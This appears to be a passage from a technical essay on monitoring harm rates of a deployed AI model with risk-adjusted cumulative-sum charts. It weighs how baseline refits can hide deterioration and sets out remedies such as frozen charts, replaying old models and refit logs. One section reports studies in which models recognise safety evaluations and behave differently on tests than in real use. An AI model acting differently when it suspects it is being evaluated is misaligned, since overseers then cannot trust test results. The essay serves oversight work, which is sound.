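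### The AI model's version as a risk feature

A risk model that includes the AI model's version as a feature can absorb a deterioration even faster. A term for each version makes that version's expected harms equal its actual harms in the fitted data, as the hospital terms do for each hospital in the Danish model.

With a version term in the model, the monthly refit in the sudden-doubling example would need only one month of data from the new release, instead of six, to absorb all of its extra harm. The sum would gain 0.39e in the first month and fall by 0.61e in each later month. On the average path, the chart would signal only if the service had at least about 12 expected harms a month, compared with 7 without the version term.

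There are good reasons to include such a term, though. Paynabar and colleagues added terms for groups of surgeons to their risk model, which improved both the estimates of its weights and the detection of changes. Surgeons work during the same period, so a term for each group can separate lasting differences between groups from changes over time. AI versions, however, often run one after another. If a release replaces the old version for everybody on the same day, a term for the version only distinguishes before the release from after it, so adjusting for it removes the change the operator wants to detect.

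Leaving the version out of the fit can distort the other weights. If a worse version handled most of the medical questions in the baseline period, the weight for medical topics will include some of that version's harm. An operator can avoid both problems by including the version when fitting the weights and then calculating every expected risk as if one fixed reference version had answered. This works only if different versions answered similar requests, because otherwise the data can't separate the effects of version and topic.

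Other features can act as a version term without the operator noticing. Examples are the calendar month and the release number of an app that gets a new AI model with every release. An automatic feature search is likely to select them because both are known before the answer exists and may predict harm very well.

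## Ways to refresh the baseline and still detect deterioration

Because outcomes alone cannot show whether the users or the AI model changed, an operator who refreshes a baseline needs either a rule that limits what a refit can absorb or information from outside the chart. The test cases for the remedies below are the same as before: harm that grows by 3% a month, and harm that doubles overnight. The chart again has R = 2 and a limit of 4.5, and the operator refits every month on the previous six months of data. Researchers have tested cautious updating in simulations of industrial charts, and OpenAI has tested a method similar to replaying old requests. The other figures for harm charts are new calculations that nobody has checked on a real service.

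### A frozen chart beside a refreshed one

The operator can score each answer with both the original risk model and the latest refit, and keep a running sum for each. The frozen chart, which uses the original model, still signals a sudden doubling after about 10 expected harms on average. Under the 3% rise, for a service that starts with two harms a month, the frozen chart has roughly an 80% chance of signaling within two years, compared with about 30% for the refreshed chart.

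The frozen chart still can't show the cause of a rise, and it loses sensitivity when the service improves. If a release cuts harm by 65%, as OpenAI estimated for some sensitive conversations in October 2025, a later doubling raises k, the ratio of actual to expected harm, only to 0.7, and the frozen chart doesn't signal. By then the refreshed chart's baseline reflects the improvement, so k starts at 1 and the chart has a fair chance of detecting the doubling.

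Each chart can therefore detect rises in harm that the other misses. If only the frozen chart signals, this suggests that the rise was too slow for the refreshed chart to detect or that the refits have already absorbed it. A signal from the refreshed chart alone suggests that harm has risen from below its original level.

Running two charts produces more false alarms than running one. In the worst case, the average interval between false alarms halves from 350 expected harms to 175, but the actual reduction is smaller because both charts score the same answers. Raising both limits from 4.5 to about 5.2 restores the interval even in the worst case, and only delays detection of a doubling from about 10 expected harms to 11.

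The frozen model also needs its inputs in their old form, so an operator who replaces the topic classifier or the grader has to keep the old one running for the frozen chart. I expect this upkeep to be the main burden, because the second running sum takes very little computation.

### Refitting the weights but keeping the level

Another option is to let a refit change how predicted risk differs between requests, but not the total predicted harm. After refitting the weights, the operator adds the same constant to every request's log odds so that the new and old models predict the same total harm on a fixed reference sample of requests.

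If harm rises by the same proportion everywhere, this method works as well as a frozen baseline. The relative weights don't change and the level is fixed, so the chart shows the full size of both the 3% rise and the sudden doubling.

It fails when harm rises in only one segment. Suppose a model expects 100 harms, 10 of them in one language, and harm in that language doubles. The total is now 110. The refit correctly learns that the language is riskier, but the total has to stay at 100, so the model expects 18.2 harms in that language and 81.8 elsewhere:

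| | Actual harms | Expected before refit | Ratio | Expected after refit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language | 20 | 10 | 2.00 | 18.2 | 1.10 |
| Everything else | 90 | 90 | 1.00 | 81.8 | 1.10 |

A chart for that language alone would have detected the doubling before the refit. After the refit, it shows a 10% rise, as do the charts for every group where harm did not change. The same thing happens more slowly if harm in that language grows by 3% a month for two years.

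Holding the constant in the logistic formula fixed is worse than holding the total fixed. The constant gives the risk of a request with none of the listed features, such as an everyday question in English. Every other group has its own weight, which a refit can raise freely. If everyday and medical requests each account for 90 expected harms and harms double in both groups, the refit raises the medical figure to 180 but leaves the everyday one at 90. There are then 360 actual harms against 270 expected, a ratio of 1.33, and the chart's sum drifts down.

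### Leaving a gap before the current data

Disease surveillance has the same problem, because an outbreak that starts slowly can raise the baseline used to detect it. A common solution is to leave the most recent data out of the baseline. The C2 method in the US Early Aberration Reporting System compares each day's count with a seven-day baseline and skips the two days in between. A later version of the Farrington algorithm, which health agencies use on weekly reports of infections, leaves the latest 26 weeks out of its baseline.

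If harm grows by a fraction g each month, a gap of m months multiplies the ratio of observed to expected harm by (1 + g)^m. If harm suddenly doubles, each month of gap keeps the doubled harm out of the baseline for one more month, which adds 0.39e to the chart's sum on average, where e is the monthly number of harms before the doubling.

| Gap | Observed/expected under the 3% rise | Harms a month needed for the average sum to reach 4.5 after a doubling |
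|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 7 |
| 3 months | 1.21 | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 1.32 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 1.58 | 0.9 |

A three-month gap helps greatly in detecting the sudden doubling but does little for the slow rise. At 3% growth, the gap must be about nine months before the ratio passes 1.44, where the sum starts to drift upwards. The baseline data are then more than a year old on average, and the operator has lost much of the benefit of refitting.

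The gap also delays adjustment to changes that aren't deterioration. If a new group of users raises the normal level of harm, the baseline takes three months longer to reflect it, and the chart may give several false alarms in that time. An operator who has already explained the change can shorten the gap for that refit.

### Giving less weight to past outbreaks

The Farrington algorithm also protects its baseline by giving less weight to unusually high past counts. It fits a regression to past counts and measures how many standard deviations, s, each count lies above the fitted value. If s exceeds a threshold, the algorithm gives the count a weight proportional to 1/s² and fits the regression again. The original threshold was 1. Later versions use 2.58, because a threshold of 1 reduces the weight of about one in six normal counts and so makes the baseline too low.

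This assumes that bad periods are short and stand out from their neighbours, as outbreaks usually do. The 3% rise doesn't stand out, because the last month of a six-month window is only about 7.5% above the window's average. A service would need nearly 1,200 harms a month for that difference to exceed 2.58 standard deviations.

A doubled month is more visible, but this helps little in a simplified version with Poisson counts. With five normal months and one doubled month in the window, the doubled month crosses the threshold only if the service normally has at least 11 harms a month. The ordinary chart would probably have signalled already for a service of that size, because that takes about 7 harms a month, so the method doesn't protect the smaller services that need it. Even for a service with 20 harms a month, the method stops working once three of the six months are bad, because they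 raise the average too much for any of them to look unusual.

Down-weighting suits brief incidents, such as a jailbreak that spreads for a week before the operator blocks it, but is less suited to a bad release that stays in place.

### Updating only while the chart looks calm

Cautious learning uses the chart's own data to determine when to update. In *CautiousLearning*, Capizzi and Masarotto (2019) provide software for the delayed updating of industrial charts described earlier. The general form of their rule allows an update once the sum of squares for n new measurements falls below An − B, and they propose A = 1.5 and B = 50.

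Huberts and colleagues derived how long this rule should take to trigger an update. If the baseline is accurate and the process has shifted by δ standard deviations, the average squared distance is 1 + δ², so the update comes after about B/(A − 1 − δ²) measurements. For a shift of half a standard deviation, that is 50/0.25 = 200 measurements. A Shewhart chart with an intended in-control ARL of 500 needs 202 measurements on average to signal the same shift, so the update is about as likely to come first as the alarm.

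They therefore propose choosing A and B based on the amount of baseline data and the size of the shift that matters. For a CUSUM and a shift of half a standard deviation, their formulas give A = 2 and B = 100 with 50 baseline measurements, which allows updates fairly readily. With 500 measurements, the formulas give A = 0, which allows no updates. They add that the formulas may not carry over to other kinds of chart, and a chart of rare harms is a different kind.

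A more direct version ties updates to the charted statistic. Zago and Capizzi (2023), in *Cautious learning*, describe fixed and continuously updated baselines as opposite ends of the trade-off between bias and precision. Their method switches between the two. They report that it detects early and small shifts much better than continuous updating does, and large, late shifts about equally well. Their printed formula updates the baseline when the statistic is above zero and stops when it is zero, but their explanation calls for the reverse, so the two cases need to be swapped in code.

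The operator of a harm chart could choose to refit at the end of a month only if the running sum is zero. With R = 2, the sum is zero for a share of about 1 − 0.693k of the time, or 31% when the baseline is right. A looser rule would allow a refit whenever the sum is below half the limit, which it is about 92% of the time.

The strict rule handles a sudden doubling well. If the sum starts at zero, the chance that it is back at zero at the end of the first bad month is only 8% for a service with three expected harms a month, and 22% for a service with one. The rule therefore prevents most of the refits that would have absorbed the deterioration. At three expected harms a month, the looser rule would allow the first of these refits more than half the time.

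The looser rule is almost useless against the 3% rise. It permits about 84% of the monthly refits, and the ratio of observed to expected harm stays near 1.11. The strict rule permits only 23% of refits at that ratio. Each blocked refit leaves the baseline a month older, which raises the ratio and makes the next refit less likely. A rough calculation for a service with 20 harms a month suggests that the baseline eventually stops updating and the chart signals within about two years. A harmless rise of 3% a month would also stop the updates and trigger a signal.

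This process is somewhat circular, because the operator uses the chart to choose the data that define normal for the chart. A deterioration too small for the chart to detect enters the baseline and makes the chart worse at screening later data. Huberts and colleagues showed this effect in 2019 by simulating a Shewhart chart with 200 baseline samples and occasional shifts of half a standard deviation. When the operator could trace and remove the bad samples, the chart flagged 2.8% of them and gave false alarms on 0.27% of the good ones. When the operator relied on the chart alone, it flagged 1.7% of the bad samples and 0.44% of the good ones.

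Selection can also make a harm chart's baseline too low. Every harmful answer lifts the sum above zero, so a rule that kept only the answers after which the sum is zero would never add a harmful one, and the expected harm would fall towards zero. Refitting on whole months avoids this, but the sum is still more likely to be zero after a month that had few harms by chance. A six-month window that ends at zero contains about two harms too few on average. This hardly matters for a service with 20 harms a month, but for a service with two it makes the baseline about 17% too low, which is enough to make false alarms three or four times as frequent.

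Self-starting charts, which update their estimates after every observation, can also absorb a fault into the baseline. According to *CUSUM ARL* (2019), they have the same in-control ARL as a chart with known parameters, provided the operator collects fresh warm-up data after every restart. The method removes the effect of a small first sample on false alarms, but if a fault persists through the restart, the warm-up data contain it. The chart by Ross and colleagues, which doesn't require a known harm rate, also discards all earlier observations when it restarts after a signal. If the operator restarts it without repairing the fault, the higher harm rate becomes the new baseline.

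### Expert review and other deployments

None of these rules can show why harm rose, so the remaining remedies are ways to look for the cause. Experts could read 50 harmful answers from before a refit and 50 from after it, in random order and without dates, and sort them by what went wrong.

If a release doubled harm by adding a new kind of failure, about 25 of the 50 later answers and none of the earlier ones would show it. After six months of 3% monthly growth, about 8 of the 50 would be extra harms, which a careful reviewer might notice. But a release can also double the rate of existing kinds of failure. The two samples then look alike, and reviewers who see only harmful answers cannot tell that harm has become more common.

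Comparison with other deployments is possible because one AI model often serves several products. If harm rises on the same day in every product that adopted a release, and in none that didn't, the release is the likely cause. If it rises in one product but stays level in others with the same model, the cause is more likely to be that product's users or instructions. The comparison works best when harm rates in the products would otherwise rise and fall together, which they may not do if the products have different users.

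Random assignment removes that weakness. The operator keeps the old version for a randomly chosen share of users, so both versions serve the same kinds of people in the same weeks. Suppose the service has 20 harms a month under the old version and the new one doubles the rate. If a tenth of the users keep the old version, the difference takes about four months to reach the usual 5% significance level. With half the users on each version, it takes just over one month, but if the release is worse, half the users have it. A frozen chart would signal in about half a month, but it couldn't separate the effect of the release from a change in the users.

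To detect the slow rise, the operator has to keep the same held-back version throughout. If the operator instead compares each new release with the one before it, every comparison shows a difference of around 3%, which is too small to distinguish from zero with any realistic number of harms.

### Running the earlier AI model on current requests

If the old model still exists, an AI operator can run it on today's requests and have a grader count how often its answers would have been harmful. A hospital can't make the same comparison, because it would have to repeat each operation on the same patient with the surgeon as he was in 1995.

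This separates the two causes that recorded outcomes confuse. Let C be the old model's harm rate on the old requests, B its rate on current requests, and A the new model's rate on current requests. Then

A/C = (B/C) × (A/B)

The first factor measures the change in the requests, and the second the change in the AI model. In the earlier example, harm per 10,000 medical requests rose from 9 to 18, either because more of the users were seriously ill or because the model got worse:

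| Cause | C: old model, old requests | B: old model, current requests | A: new model, current requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| More ill users | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Worse AI model | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The operator doesn't need to know about the illness, since it affects both models' answers to the same requests. If nothing in the conversation reveals the illness, but it still determines whether an answer does harm, the grader will miss it, though the harm chart's labels usually wouldn't reflect it either.

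Replaying 100,000 medical requests should produce about 180 harmful answers from the old model if the users changed and about 90 if the model got worse. Random variation is unlikely to obscure that difference. Under the 3% monthly rise, the age of the comparison model matters most. Distinguishing this month's model from last month's would take nearly 9,000 harmful answers from each. A model from a year ago should produce 30% less harm than the current one, so about 100 harmful answers from it would usually be enough to show the difference. An operator should therefore keep one old version as a long-term reference, as well as the latest predecessor.

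OpenAI already runs the reverse of this test, called deployment simulation, to predict how an unreleased model will behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it among the company's current methods. According to TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026), the unreleased model responds to a sample of real past conversations, which makes it less likely to detect the test and behave better than usual. I infer that the same method should work for checking a baseline, using an old model and new conversations, but I know of no published test of this.

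The method has serious limits because each conversation depends on the model's earlier replies. By the tenth message, the user is responding to nine answers from the new model, and the old model would have to continue a conversation it might never have had. The replay measures how each model handles the next message, but not how each would have shaped the conversation. If a new release keeps people talking for longer, and long conversations are riskier, the replay counts the extra risk as a change in the requests even though the release caused it. A language model could play the user and restart each conversation from the first message, but the result would then depend on how realistic the simulated user is.

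Operators also retire old models to free up hardware, and a company that rents its model from a supplier may have no say. Keeping only the model isn't enough, because harm also depends on the instructions, filters and tools around it. Even with last year's search tool, an old model may find different pages today.

The same grader has to grade both models' answers, which means regrading the old model's answers instead of reusing last year's labels. The grader should not be shown which model wrote each answer. Even then, a grader built on the new model might grade answers that resemble its own more leniently, so human experts should check a sample.

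### Fixed test prompts

A cheaper way to hold the requests constant is to give every release the same test prompts. Changes in what users ask can't affect the result, and the operator can choose difficult prompts so that harm is common enough to measure. With 10,000 prompts and a harm rate of 5%, the first release gives about 500 harmful answers. If the rate grew 3% a month, a release a year later would give about 710, far more than chance would explain. A doubling between releases would be obvious immediately.

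The comparison assumes that each release of the AI model treats the prompts as it treats real requests, which is doubtful for recent models. In pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute, in 96% of cases a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). That doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, but Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticizes Anthropic for estimating neither the size nor the direction of the effect.

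*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on safety tests and in similar situations during real use, and all six did worse on the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the results in opposite directions. A new release could therefore score better or worse on the same prompts only because it infers a different purpose for them.

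Prompts also go out of date. A set written before a new tool existed doesn't test the tool, and a model may have seen old prompts in its training data. I would investigate if the score on a fixed set got worse, but I wouldn't raise the baseline just because the score hadn't changed, since that is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

### Keeping a record of every refit

A slow deterioration escapes a refreshed chart because each refit forgives a little of it and nobody adds up the total. The operator can add it up with very little work. At each refit, before discarding the old model, score the same recent requests with both models and record

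r = harms the new baseline expects / harms the old baseline expects

Both models see the same requests, so a change in the recorded case mix doesn't affect the ratio much. Multiplying the ratios from successive refits gives the total movement of the baseline since monitoring began. Under the 3% rise, starting from a stable period, the record looks like this:

| Months of growth | Product of the refit ratios | Observed/expected on the refreshed chart | Product × observed/expected |
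|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 12 | 1.29 | 1.11 | 1.43 |
| 18 | 1.54 | 1.11 | 1.70 |
| 24 | 1.84 | 1.11 | 2.03 |

No single refit raises the baseline by more than about 3%, and the chart never shows more than 11% excess harm. But after two years the product shows that the baseline has risen by 84%, and multiplying it by the current excess gives the full doubling. When the doubling is sudden, the product reaches 1.33 after two refits and 2 after six, so it also shows a deterioration that the chart missed.

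If the refits change only the level, random errors don't build up in the product of the ratios, because each intermediate baseline appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator and cancels. Only the errors of the first and last baselines remain. With 100 harms in the first and 126 in the last, the product has a relative standard error of about 13%. An operator could investigate whenever the product passes 1.3, which is about two standard errors above 1. The 3% rise would cross that threshold after 13 months. Checking every month makes a false alarm more likely, so a service with few harms may need a higher threshold.

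When refits also change the weights, the cancellation is no longer exact, because each ratio depends on that month's traffic. Scoring one stored sample of requests with every model avoids this, but the sample gradually stops resembling real use. The operator should also track a separate product for each important segment. If harm doubles in a language that accounts for a tenth of all expected harms, the overall product rises only to 1.10, while the product for that language reaches 2.

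Readers can't tell from the product why the baseline moved, so the record should include a reason beside each ratio. One sensible rule is to raise the baseline only after someone has written down a cause and the evidence for it, and someone who isn't responsible for the release has agreed. The evidence should also account for the size of the rise. If a new grader finds 15% more harm in a stored set of old answers, that justifies raising the baseline by 15%. If the refit would raise it by 30%, the rest is unexplained and should stay visible on the chart.

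Without an accepted reason, the operator can still refit the weights while holding each segment's expected harm at its old level on the stored sample, which avoids the failure of slope-only updating. This gives up some accuracy. A harmless change that nobody can explain will keep causing alarms, and staff may be tempted to stop the alarms by inventing a reason.

A decrease in the baseline should have to be larger than chance would explain or have a documented cause. Estimates vary by chance, so if only increases needed a reason, the baseline would settle on the lowest estimate. If each refit has an error of 10% and the errors are independent, the lowest of 12 estimates is about 16% too low on average. That would roughly quadruple the false alarms, and people would soon start ignoring them.
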